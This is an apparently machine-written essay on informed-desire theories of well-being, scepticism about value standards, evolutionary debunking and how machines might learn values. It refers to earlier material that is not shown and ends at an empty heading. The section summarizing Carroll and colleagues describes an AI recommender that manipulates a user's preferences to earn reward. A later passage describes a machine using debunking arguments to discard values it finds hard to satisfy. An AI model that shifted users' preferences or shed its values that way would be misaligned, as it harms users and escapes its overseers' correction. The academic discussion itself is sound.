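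Rosati (1995) calls the informed self an Ideal Advisor and asks why the actual person should listen to it. According to Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, she argues that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about. But becoming fully informed would change someone a great deal, so the actual person might object that this advisor isn't really her. Rosati doesn't think this alone is a reason to reject the advisor, since we might still defer to somebody who addresses the concerns that made us seek advice. She worries more that the same changes could give the advisor traits the actual person would find repugnant.

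She also objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, although people hold ideals that conflict with their motives. For example, a timid man may wish he were brave. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that such ideals are part of what motivates the man, so his informed self would take them into account.

Shemmer raises a difficulty that remains even if the adviser is recognisably the same person. Suppose John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. His desire shows only what would suit John, not what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, an informed self who wants leisure for himself and hard work for the actual self may be pursuing his own ends. He needs some rule for turning his desires into advice. Requiring him to be benevolent would be circular, because being benevolent means wanting what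 is good for the other person, which is what the account was supposed to explain. Or suppose the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. He may want the actual self to convert too, but Shemmer thinks the actual self could reasonably refuse.

### A judge who has lived every life

Even a kind adviser has to find out what the lives are like. Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that this is unworkable, because a judge can assess some lives only by living them, and living one life can leave the judge unable to live another without bias.

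The simplest way to compare lives is to have one judge live them one after another and remember them all. Sobel considers an Amish person who doesn't know what other options society offers. Suppose the judge comes to this life after thirty years as a touring musician. When she gets up at dawn to milk the cows, she remembers hotels and applause, and may feel bored or relieved. An Amish farmer who has never left the community feels neither. If the judge's memories affect what she does and feels, she learns only what farming is like for a retired musician. If they have no effect, she is living the farmer's life but isn't comparing it with anything. Changing the order doesn't help, because she would still bring memories to every life except the first.

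The other design uses amnesia. The judge forgets each life before she starts the next, and recovers all her memories at the end. She lives each life as its owner would, but she still has to compare them. Suppose she scored farming at 0.8 while she was a farmer and touring at 0.8 while she was a musician. She used a different scale each time, and the other life would have scored low on either one. She could rescore both lives on the scale she has at the end, but suddenly recalling a life from a new point of view may be very unlike living it. For example, she may remember that evening prayers moved her but no longer see why.

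Sobel also suspects that the amnesia procedure might drive the judge insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but crazy88 and the co-author reply that anyone who could stay sane through it may be too unlike the original person to judge for her. Rosati reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a fully informed judge would have to occupy conflicting points of view at once.

Even if the judge survives all this, her outlook will keep changing, so her advice this year may contradict her advice next year. Having known a much better life, she might also regard an ordinary one as most people would regard their own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead. She might conclude this because of how much she would lose by living that life, rather than because the life is bad.

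### Can a fallible judge do the job?

Many defenders no longer require a perfect judge. In *Against utilitarianism*, the pseudonymous essayist gwern argues that Sobel's case depends on the premise that the judge must never err. To show how demanding this premise is, gwern strengthens Sobel's argument with Rice's theorem from computer science. The theorem implies that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no single method can correctly sort every program into the two groups. If lives were programs, no judge could rate all of them correctly. But the same reasoning would count against nearly every ethical theory, so gwern concludes that we should allow the judge to make mistakes.

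A reader of that post thought judging lives was easy, because anyone can tell that Alice, who spends the day with a good book, has a better day than Bob, who gets beaten up by angry baboons. gwern replied that recognizing one program that will stop doesn't refute Turing's proof that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Both can be right, because a fallible judge can establish that Alice has the better day and still fail to rank farming against touring, which is the kind of comparison people want help with.

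Gwern's survey of the literature includes two other replies. Stephen Campbell (2006) compares lives in pairs and accepts a ranking that is accurate but imprecise, much like people's rankings of ice cream flavours. Anton Tupa (2006) denies that the judge must take up the point of view of the person living the life, because he doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. On Tupa's view, a good description might be enough, as close observation was for Plato's judge of the tyrant.

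A third suggestion, from crazy88 and the co-author, replaces the single judge with a parliament. Many versions of the person, developed from different starting points along different paths, vote and trade with one another. None of them needs amnesia. But no member can compare her life with all the others, and if most possible lives would drive the person insane, a parliament chosen at random would have an insane majority. The two authors offer the parliament only as a way to find out roughly what somebody values, and don't claim that its votes make anything valuable.

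David Enoch (2005) explained why it matters whether a judge detects what is good for a person or makes it good by desiring it. We charge a watch's battery because the watch can be wrong about the time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, charging it would be pointless. Similarly, it makes sense to inform a judge who is trying to detect what is good for a person. A philosopher who holds that the judge's desires make things good needs another reason to want the judge informed.

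### Informed selves who disagree

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to full-information accounts, doubts that there is a single fully informed version of a person to consult. Suppose an altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, would turn him into an egoist. He thinks of it as brainwashing now, but after reading it he would say it had opened his eyes. Full information seems to require reading it. But if he reads it first, he may read everything else as an egoist, and if he reads it last, it may no longer persuade him. He could therefore end up with different values depending on the order in which he learned the same information.

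He might ask each informed self whether the route that produced it was good. The egoist and the altruist would probably both say yes. Even a victim of real brainwashing might approve of it afterwards, because it led him to what he now cares about. By Mayo's test, such approval is not evidence that the route was good, because he would have approved of almost any route.

Carlsmith allows that the informed selves might converge, or at least agree on many questions. Hardly any plausible version of a person would devote her life to eating bricks, so she can safely rule that out. On questions that divide the informed selves, such as whether to be an altruist, she would still have to choose which self to follow.

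### Choosing before you know

People usually have to choose before they have had the experience that would inform their choice. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say they love it, but that you can't understand what it is like until you become one.

In the usual way of deciding, as *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* (2022) describes it, you first judge what the new experience would be like and how valuable it would be, then weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose staying human is worth 0.6. If becoming a vampire has an even chance of being worth 0.9 or 0.1, its expected value is 0.5, and you should stay human. Paul objects that you cannot know the 0.9 and the 0.1. *Reply to Symposiasts* (Paul 2019) describes this as a hole in the model where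 the value of the experience would normally go.

One response is to spread probability over the possible values of becoming a vampire and decide by the average. If you treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the average is 0.5 and you stay human. But if you use the range from 0.4 to 1, the average is 0.7 and you become a vampire. Reports from people who have had the experience might narrow the range. The experience would still change your tastes, so drinking blood may be worth 0.9 to the vampire and nothing to the human who has to decide.

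Paul suggests choosing for the sake of revelation, which means deciding whether you want to discover what the new life is like, whatever it turns out to be. *Choosing to be changed* objects that this overlooks a person's practical identity and moral reasons if it is the only basis for the choice. A father of three who is curious about becoming a vampire, for example, also has his children to consider. And wanting to find out what an option is like is a reason to try it, but it is not evidence that the option is the best one.

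Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in *Big Decisions* (2006), described such choices as involving an Old Person before the change and a New Person after it. She tells of a man who put off having children because he didn't want to become boring like his friends who had them. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. The New Person approves of a result that the Old Person would condemn. Ullmann-Margalit thinks each can be rational by his own values even if there is no rational way to move from one set of values to the other.

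In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that this picture leaves out the gradual way people usually acquire values. A student who finds symphonies dull may take a music-appreciation class because she wants to come to love them. She can't yet say what is good about them. She keeps going partly for reasons she already understands, such as a good grade, but she treats these as stand-ins for better reasons she hopes to grasp later. Callard calls these stand-in reasons proleptic.

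After a month, the student can ask whether she hears more in the music than she did, and she can still quit, whereas a new vampire finds out what the change is like only when it is too late to turn back. But a recruit to a cult also moves by small steps, and each may make the next more appealing. Growing enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence that the student or the recruit has found something valuable. The student has somewhat better evidence if she can now pick out a theme she used to miss, though that doesn't prove that hearing it is worth the effort.

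### Weighing past, present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), accepts that a person's past, present and future selves disagree in their values and proposes averaging those values. The person scores each option by each self's values, gives each self a weight, and chooses the option with the highest weighted average. Past selves can deserve some weight because they may have made sacrifices for a project that the present self could abandon.

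Suppose a lawyer is thinking of becoming a nurse. She expects to come to love nursing, but she isn't drawn to it now.

| Whose values | Stay a lawyer | Become a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Past self | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Present self | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Future self after that choice | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If she gives the three selves weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, staying scores 0.62 and nursing 0.47, so she stays. If the weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the score for staying is again 0.62, but nursing scores 0.71, so she leaves. With the past self's weight fixed at 0.1, she leaves if the future self's weight is above 0.55.

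Pettigrew gives people considerable freedom to set the weights. The lawyer might weight each year of her life equally, which would favour her future self if most of her career is still ahead. But the same rule would favour any change that reliably leaves people pleased with it, however it does so. Averaging the scores also assumes that a 0.9 from the future nurse means the same as a 0.9 from the present lawyer, and she can never be both at once to compare them.

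In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes a case in which your later preferences don't help you choose, however much weight you give them. You know that marrying would make you wish you were single, and that staying single would make you wish you had married. With other choices, people come to prefer whatever they chose. In both kinds of case, you would feel the same regret or satisfaction afterwards whichever option was better, so that feeling can't certify your choice.

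### Addiction and sour grapes

Unlike most judges, an addict may have experienced both sides of the comparison. Suppose a woman lived without drugs until she was thirty, has used heroin for three years, and says that she prefers her present life. Mill could exclude her only by arguing that she had lost her capacity for the pleasures she gave up. Her score for the drug was 0.1 before she tried it and is 0.9 now. The happy father's score for parenthood may have changed in the same way.

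Parenthood produces preferences too, so the fact that the drug produced hers is not enough to discredit it. Carlsmith discusses a narrower test, which he credits to conversations with Carl Shulman. Under this test, a change of mind is suspect if the process that caused it would have worked whatever view or preference it instilled. A drug that made people love anything they did while taking it would fail. Love of one's family or home town might fail too, because someone who grew up in a different family or town would have loved that one instead.

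Some cases are easier. Harry Frankfurt (1971) distinguished the unwilling addict, who wants the drug but wishes she didn't, from the willing addict, who is glad to want it. An unwilling addict's own values already count against the drug. The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued since the 1990s that an addictive drug can make people want it more without making them enjoy it more. If the woman enjoys each dose less than the last but goes to greater lengths to get it, her choices are poor evidence that the drug makes her life more pleasant.

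The hard case is the willing addict who still enjoys heroin. If she stayed clean for a year and then rated both lives again, the treatment and new friends would also have changed her, so a preference for sobriety would need explaining as much as her preference for heroin does now. She could instead look at facts that don't depend on which state she judges from, such as whether she is healthy, sees her children, and can turn down a dose when she has good reason to. Her sober self and her addicted self could agree on these facts and still disagree about how much each one matters.

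The addict comes to value something more because she has had it. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about the opposite process, in which someone values a thing less because he can't have it, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. He distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to want what is available, because the fox doesn't realise why his taste has changed.

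If the fox scored the grapes at 0.8 before he jumped and 0.3 afterwards, the food within his reach may now rank highest, in which case he can honestly say he has the best option. But he would have marked the grapes down whether they were sweet or sour, so the new score is no evidence about the grapes. If someone lowers the branch and his score goes back up as soon as he can reach them, lack of access was keeping it down. Elster uses reversals like this to tell adaptation from learning. A fox who had learned by tasting that the grapes were sour would still avoid them after the branch came down.

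The check is harder to apply to a whole life. A woman who grew up where girls couldn't go to school may say she never wanted to go. If someone offers her a school place when she is fifty and she turns it down, her answer partly reflects the life she has built without schooling. Not all adaptation is a mistake, though. A runner who loses a leg and takes up chess may come to care less about running, and he isn't necessarily fooling himself about either pursuit.

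### A formal model of changing rewards

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study a similar problem in software that can change its users' preferences. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, a single reward function scores every step. Their model adds the user's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates what happens. Each θ has its own reward function, Rθ. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so the same step can earn different rewards depending on which Rθ scores it. They call this model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP.

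A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total reward when every step is scored with Rθ. Sometimes one policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach, so it doesn't matter which version of her scores it. When no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

In their main example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob scores each showing −100, and converted Bob scores it +100. We will count doing nothing as 0 and run the system for ten steps.

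Suppose the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Showing him conspiracies every time then earns −100 once and +100 nine times, for a total of 800, so the system converts him. If it scores all ten steps by his original preferences, the same policy earns −1,000, and the system leaves him alone. If it scores them by his final preferences, the policy earns 1,000, and the system would convert him even if it had only one step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time resemble the first rule, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

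Whether sticking to the original preferences is cautious depends on where Bob starts. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, that rule makes the system keep him one and pull him back if he drifts away. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition gets him to write. He turns out to hate the life, which he now scores at −10 per step, but the system keeps encouraging him because his original self would have wanted it to.

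The researchers compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts. One uses the preferences the person would have developed without the system, and another uses whichever preferences the designers judge correct. Each rule either allows influence that seems undesirable or makes the system too cautious to be much use. Under the most protective rule, a policy is acceptable only if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Natural Bob objects to any showing, so the system does nothing. The rule would also block a therapist's program if the patient's present self objected to treatment that his later self would welcome.

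More information about Bob would not settle the question, because the system in the model already knows all his possible reward functions and how its actions change them. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people can react differently to the same mathematics when the story changes. For example, if the −100 and +100 belong to a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves the later ones, many people would now side with the later self. The rewards are the same in both cases, so if these people are right to treat the boy and Bob differently, the reason must be something other than the rewards.

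## Can a party to the dispute also be the judge?

People who side with the boy at the piano but not with converted Bob are relying on a standard that the model doesn't contain, and someone could ask why that standard is right. More experience would not answer the question, because two judges who have tried every option without being changed by any of them may still use different scales.

Sextus Empiricus argues in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* that neither judge can settle the matter. He probably lived in the second or third century CE, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014). He was a Pyrrhonian sceptic, meaning he was skilled at finding an equally strong argument against any argument he met. The Pyrrhonians suspended judgement because they said they were still looking for the truth, not because they claimed it was beyond reach.

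### Judges who belong to one side

Sextus begins with animals, noting that people enjoy myrrh while beetles can't bear it, and that sea water poisons people but suits fish. A human who declares that myrrh really is pleasant is a party to the dispute. Sextus says that we are therefore "more in need of being judged than being ourselves able to judge" (Mary Mills Patrick's translation, *Sextus Empiricus and Greek Scepticism*, 1899). Producing evidence doesn't help, because we can't rely on evidence that isn't apparent to us, and relying on evidence that is apparent to us assumes that we can trust how things appear to humans, which is the point in dispute.

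People disagree with each other too. A Platonist will tell us to believe Plato, and an Epicurean, Epicurus. Sextus calls it childish to follow the majority, because nobody can ask everyone, and what is common here may be rare in nations we have never heard of.

One person's judgments can conflict. Honey tastes sweet to him when he is well and bitter when he has jaundice. Sextus questions the usual preference for the healthy taste, because health is also a bodily condition and may alter the taste of honey just as illness does. Whoever compares the two tastes is always in some condition himself, well or ill, awake or asleep, and we tend to believe whatever is affecting us at the moment.

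This part of the argument has a weakness, because a party to a dispute can still be right and can sometimes show it. Suppose a colour-blind man says that two balls of wool are the same colour, and a woman with normal sight says they differ. He secretly numbers the balls, then repeatedly shuffles them behind his back and asks her to pick out the red one. If she picks the same number fifty times running, he has good evidence that she sees a difference he can't. The test works because both of them accept the numbers, which don't depend on who is right, but it wouldn't show whether red wool is nicer than green.

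### A criterion needs a proof

Sextus has a second argument, which applies to anyone who brings in outside help. He uses "criterion" for whatever a person relies on to tell true from false, so an agent's standard is a criterion for what is worth choosing. Someone who prefers one appearance to another without a criterion gives us no reason to agree. If they have a criterion, we can ask whether it is a true one. If they say yes without proof, we again have no reason to agree. If they offer a proof, they must have used a criterion to judge it sound. Using the same criterion makes the argument circular, while a different one needs its own proof, and so on forever.

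In Book II, Sextus applies this to the philosophers' dispute over whether any criterion of truth exists. To settle it, they would need a criterion they all accept, but to get one they would first have to settle the dispute. Philosophers now call this the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* gives its older names, the "wheel" and the "diallelus".

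The agent that scored A at 0.6 can quickly end up reasoning in a circle. It trusts its scale because the scale ranks the best options highest, and it knows they are the best because they score highest. If it uses a second scale to support the first, we can ask why it trusts the second.

The agent could stop giving reasons and just assume that its scale is right. Sextus answers that the other side could then assume the opposite, also without proof, and deserve just as much belief. He adds that if assuming something proved it, we might as well assume the conclusion and skip the argument.

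Montaigne repeated the argument in his *Apology for Raymond Sebond* (1580). To judge appearances we need an instrument, to verify the instrument we need a demonstration, and to verify the demonstration we need an instrument. A fair judge of appearances would have to be neither young nor old, neither well nor ill, and Montaigne says no such judge exists. He also compares the mind, which has only its impressions of things, to a man who has never met Socrates and so can't say whether a portrait looks like him. The agent's picture of what is worth choosing may likewise be accurate, but the agent can't find out by studying that picture more closely.

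Sextus holds that a sceptic can still act despite this argument. He distinguishes the criterion people use to decide what is real from the one they use to decide what to do, and he accepts appearances as the second. A sceptic eats when hungry, follows local customs and practises a trade, without claiming that any of this is good by nature. An agent can likewise keep choosing A, because the argument undermines only its claim to have shown that its standard is right.

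### A fuel gauge that confirms itself

William Alston described a modern relative of the wheel in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). Suppose someone argues that her eyesight is reliable because on Monday she seemed to see a cup and there was a cup, on Tuesday she seemed to see a dog and there was a dog, and so on for a year. She knows there was a cup only because she looked. She has to trust her eyesight to accept the premises, even though "my eyesight is reliable" is not one of them, as it would be in an ordinary circular argument. Alston called this epistemic circularity.

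Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion, as long as her eyesight is reliable and she doesn't have to establish this before believing what she sees. But it would give someone who doubted her eyesight no reason to trust it, and a fortune-teller could use the same argument for a crystal ball.

Jonathan Vogel's *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000) gives an example that shows what is odd about letting a party judge its own case. Roxanne believes her car's fuel gauge, though she has never checked its accuracy. Each time she looks at it, she notes the reading and the amount of fuel in the tank, which she takes from the reading. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is accurate. Vogel called this reasoning bootstrapping.

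In Vogel's story the gauge works. Suppose instead that the tank holds 60 litres and the gauge reads 20 litres too high:

| Morning | Gauge reading | Fuel, according to Roxanne's notes | Fuel in the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Tuesday | 44 | 44 | 24 |
| Wednesday | 38 | 38 | 18 |

The gauge's error, the reading minus the fuel in the tank, is 20 every day. Roxanne has instead calculated the reading minus itself, which would be 0 with any gauge, however many mornings she repeated it. Vogel used the case against reliabilism, the theory that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. With a good gauge, each of Roxanne's steps seems to pass that test, so the theory seems to imply that she now knows her gauge is accurate, though Vogel thought she obviously doesn't.

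Roxanne could detect some faults from the gauge alone. If the reading rose while she was driving, she would know something was wrong, because driving uses up petrol. But a gauge that always reads 20 litres too high falls just as an accurate one does. To detect that fault, she needs something like a petrol pump. When the gauge reads 30 litres, filling her 60-litre tank should take another 30, but the pump will deliver 50.

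If a reward signal replaces the gauge, the true reward corresponds to the fuel and the observed reward to the reading. An agent chooses A, receives 0.6, and records that A is worth 0.6. After a thousand trials, it finds that its records match its observed rewards perfectly. The records of Van Roy's learner, sitting on the stepping stone, would match its rewards just as well. A later question covers a formal result about observed reward that makes the learner's difficulty precise. The pump corresponds to anyone who can see what the agent is doing and knows what it was for, like the people who noticed the goblins. It is hard to say what the pump would be for a person who wonders about all of her values at once.

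### Starting from what we are sure of

Roderick Chisholm, who did much to revive the problem, says in *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982) that he is tempted to think nobody has begun to philosophise until they have seen "how unappealing, in the end, each of the possible solutions is".

Chisholm separated two questions, what we know and how we decide whether we know it. According to *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on Chisholm's "The Problem of the Criterion"*, the sceptic holds that we need an answer to each before we can answer the other. Chisholm borrowed Descartes's example of sorting the good apples in a barrel from the bad. We can't sort them without a test for good apples, and we can't check the test without apples we already know are good. Those he called methodists start with the test, while Chisholm, a particularist, started with the apples. He admitted that this begs the question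 against the sceptic, but he thought every other answer did too.

For values, a particularist would start from verdicts that are more certain than any theory, such as that it is wrong to torture a child for fun. Such verdicts can expose some bad standards. The diner who ranks restaurants by the weight of the food has to give top marks to a bucket of cold porridge, and anyone who has eaten a good meal can see that this ranking is wrong.

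Sextus would say that an opponent could start from the opposite verdicts. This is too quick, because people can assume something without finding it believable, and hardly anyone can sincerely believe that agony is good in itself. His reply is stronger where sincere people do disagree. Plato's money-lover is as sure about her cases as the philosopher is about his, and each would build a standard that fits their own verdicts. Particularism entitles both of them to keep those verdicts for now, but it gives neither a way to discover that the verdicts came from an unreliable source.

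Chisholm also held that we may trust perception and memory unless something about the particular occasion gives us a reason not to. Somebody could extend the same default trust to her values. The best argument for doing so is that she has no alternative, since she can't examine one of her faculties without using another, and a sceptic who argues with her is trusting his own reasoning. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid defended this kind of trust, but he also wrote that if we doubted a man's honesty, it would be ridiculous to settle the matter by asking him.

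Default trust justifies relying on a value until there is a specific reason to doubt it. It doesn't supply that reason, but it lets a person notice one. The man with jaundice trusts his sense of taste, but he also trusts his doctor, who tells him that the illness makes honey taste bitter. Someone who discovers that a hypnotist made her despise music could correct herself in the same way, by relying on her other beliefs and values. She could not do this if the hypnotist had changed all of them to match. A lifelong member of a cult may have no value left that conflicts with the cult's, so default trust would justify him in keeping the values he has.

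### Making cases and principles agree

Reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), requires more than trust. You take your considered judgements about particular cases, look for principles that would explain them, and test those principles on further cases. When a judgement and a principle conflict, you revise whichever one makes the whole fit together better. *Machines learning values*, by the philosopher Steve Petersen (2020), reports fairly broad agreement among philosophers that some form of this method is the way to find moral principles.

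For example, someone who thinks doctors should save as many lives as possible may also be sure that a surgeon mustn't kill one healthy patient to give his organs to five others. She might limit the principle or decide that her horror at the surgeon was squeamishness. In the "wide" form of the method, she would also weigh psychology, history and other background theories.

The resulting standard is better supported than an unquestioned one, because she could have found conflicts and had to repair them. But if a mistaken standard is coherent, she will find no conflicts in it. Petersen compares this kind of reasoning to planning the tables at a wedding, where you score how well each pair of guests gets along and look for the arrangement with the highest total. Suppose an honour-lover believes that fame is the best thing in life, that obscurity is misery and that winning is worth great pain.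 Each pair of these convictions fits together and scores +1, for a total of 3. A philosopher has three convictions about learning that also score 3. If the honour-lover swaps one of his convictions for one of the philosopher's that clashes with his other two, his total falls to 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. He would have to become less coherent before he could become a coherent philosopher, so a method that only accepts changes that improve the fit leaves him with the convictions he started with.

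Richard Brandt objected that coherence makes a set of beliefs more credible only if some of them were credible to begin with, and that holding a belief doesn't make it credible. Without some initially credible beliefs, the method just rearranges our prejudices. The wide version does better when a standard depends on a false claim about the world. Many defenders of slavery relied on claims about enslaved people that anybody could have checked, and without those claims their principles were much harder to reconcile with their other beliefs. But this advantage doesn't help with a man who knows all the facts and doesn't care about strangers, because he has no false claim to give up.

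### Did evolution take our values off course?

Learning where a standard came from might give him, or anyone, a reason to doubt it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true by coincidence, but you would have had it whether or not it was true, so you are no longer justified in holding it.

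Sharon Street argued in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that evolution has acted something like that pill. People care more for their own children than for strangers' and feel bound to return favours because ancestors with these tendencies left more descendants. Darwin had suggested that if people were raised like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

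Street argues against realism, the view that some things are valuable independently of what anyone thinks. She gives realists two options. They can say that natural selection had nothing to do with the truth about value, but then our values match that truth only by luck, as if we had tried to sail to Bermuda by letting the wind and tides carry the boat. Or they can say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth. That is a scientific claim, and Street thinks it is a poor one, because caring for one's children helps them survive whether or not it is truly valuable, so the truth about its value adds nothing to the explanation of why we value it.

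Street argues that reflection does not solve this problem. People have criticised and revised their values for thousands of years, but they criticised each value by relying on others that selection had also influenced. The woman and the hypnotist faced the same difficulty. Street does not conclude that our values are mistaken. She gives up realism and holds that what is valuable depends on our attitudes. If she is right, there was never a truth independent of those attitudes for evolution to lead us away from.

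Katia Vavova replied in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014) that the argument can't establish as much as its most ambitious defenders want. To show that evolution led our values astray, we need some idea of which values are right. If we may assume that survival is usually good and pain usually bad, then selection seems to have pushed us in roughly the right direction. Without any assumptions about what is valuable, we can't tell whether the beliefs that helped our ancestors are likely to be true. No test of all our values is possible if it can't rely on any of them. Our senses and reasoning couldn't pass that kind of test either, so demanding one would lead to doubt about nearly everything.

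Vavova's point defeats the argument that our values are probably all wrong, but it doesn't certify them. If no test could show that the whole set is mistaken, then no test could show that it is right, at least in Mayo's sense. Smaller debunking arguments avoid the objection because they hold some values fixed while testing others. Dale and Saad give several examples, including François Jaquet's (2022) argument that our preference for our own species comes from tribal tendencies that don't track moral truth. This argument can give someone who already thinks tribalism is a bad guide to how much others matter a reason to doubt the preference, but it won't persuade someone who approves of tribalism.

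### Can anything learn what to want in the end?

Designers who don't know how to write down the right values for a machine might hope that it could learn them. Petersen argues that it is puzzling what this could mean. The chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen above its knights, but only because queens help more in winning games, and it would sacrifice the queen to win. The queen has instrumental value for the program, while winning is its final value, which it pursues for its own sake.

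Petersen says that learning differs from arbitrary change because it uses feedback about error. If a cosmic ray rearranged your brain and improved it, you wouldn't have learned anything. So to learn a new final value, an agent would have to measure how far its present one falls short of some further standard, and that standard would be its real final value. This is Sextus's regress again, except that the agent stops at a standard it has no way to correct.

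The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) Petersen draws on, describes a machine that considers many possible scales of value. It might be 3% confident that the first is right and 17% confident in the second. It acts on the average of the scales, weighted by its confidence, and adjusts the percentages as it learns about the world. But something has to make a scale count as right, such as matching the values its designer wrote down and sealed in an envelope. The machine can learn a great deal about what the envelope contains, but it can't learn that it should have been given a different envelope.

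Petersen is willing to call this learning, because people seem to do the same. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge stops hoarding money and becomes generous and cheerful. We could say that he learned a new final value, or that he had always wanted to be happy and discovered what that involved. An agent with a vague enough final goal can learn by making the goal more specific. But it can also engage in what Petersen calls thinkful wishing, adjusting what it wants to match what it already has, like the fox that decided it didn't want the grapes it couldn't reach.

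Something has to decide when to revise the goal and when to keep it and try harder. Petersen's candidate is overall coherence. He illustrates the problem with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between a post at Columbia and an offer from Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored the two on ten objectives. Petersen imagines three:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
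| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Harvard wins by 67 to 61 with weights of 5, 3 and 2, but Columbia wins by 69 to 61 with weights of 3, 3 and 4. The scores don't determine which weights to use. Petersen thinks people agonise over such choices because some mixtures really are better for them than others, and that a vague word like "happiness" refers to the better mixture. The agonising is evidence that people believe this, but they would agonise just as much if they were wrong. The Raiffas also acted for a week as if they had made up their minds, to see how they slept. That was sensible, but the evidence still came from the same two people.

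Petersen proposes giving machines many simple rewards and letting them work out what lies behind them all. A machine rewarded only for the sight of smiles might fill the world with tiny smiley faces. One that also responded to laughter, contented sighs, brain scans and the absence of coercion might have to form the idea of human happiness. Using several signals is better than using one, because signals that work in different ways will rarely all be wrong in the same direction. But the designers have to choose the rewards and how to combine them, and Petersen admits that with a superintelligent machine there may be no second attempt. Even if the method succeeds, the machine will have found what the designers' signals have in common, and whether that is the right thing to want still depends on the designers.

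### Machines that meet the debunking arguments

Dale and Saad ask what follows if the designers' values are open to debunking. Designers can't avoid trusting their own values by telling an AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is. Choosing that criterion is another value judgement, so an argument that debunks all our values debunks it too.

The machine may also come across debunking arguments itself. It would know that its values came from human trainers, who are products of natural selection and often try to influence others for reasons that have little to do with truth. It could reasonably wonder whether it had been given those values for reasons unrelated to their truth. Dale and Saad doubt that designers could keep the arguments from it, because the premises are scattered throughout its training data and a capable system could work out the rest. If designers trained it to accept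 every debunking argument, anybody with a clever one could change its values. If they trained it to accept only good ones, it might still go too far. It might learn to distrust tribal feeling towards other species, for example, and then stop thinking that friends and family matter. It could also seek out arguments against whichever of its values were hardest to satisfy, as an excuse to drop them.

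They recommend that a machine should err towards changing its values too little, and that people should be able to correct it. They argue that one wrong change could make a safe system dangerous, while responding correctly to these arguments would not be enough to make a dangerous system safe.

One proposal would give power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. In a toy example, the members are three copies of GPT-4, trained to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who holds that some acts are wrong even when they produce the best result) and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers show them invented evidence that humans evolved to believe early death is bad for reasons unconnected to moral truth. The members then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person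 doesn't exist. If the vote must be unanimous, any one member can block the killing.

Sextus would point out that every member of this parliament is a party to the dispute. The design doesn't need any of them to be a qualified judge, because it relies on their being unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. Shared mistakes are more likely when the members are similar, and three copies of one model have learned from the same text. Doing nothing when the members disagree isn't always safe either. Dale and Saad concede that the approach loses much of its appeal in combat or on a motorway, where failing to agree may do as much harm as agreeing on the wrong thing.

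## What can be proved about untried options?

A parliament of AIs that agreed about what is worth having still wouldn't know how good an option is if none of its members had tried it. So the first of the agent's two claims, that A is the best option by the agent's own scale, is still unsettled. To examine this claim alone, suppose the scale is right and never changes, and the agent reads it correctly. The agent has scored A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, and has not tried C.

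Statisticians call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after the one-armed bandit, an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out different amounts on average, and he can learn about a machine only by playing it. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) models each arm as a probability distribution over rewards. At each step the agent picks an arm and receives an independent draw from it.

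Some players want to earn as much as possible along the way, so they try to keep their regret low. Regret is the gap between what they earn and what the best arm would have earned them. Others only want to name the best arm at the end, like a company that shows visitors two versions of a web page to find out which sells more. Strategies that minimise regret do poorly at this second task because they soon stop playing arms that look bad and so learn little about them.

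### Two worlds with the same record

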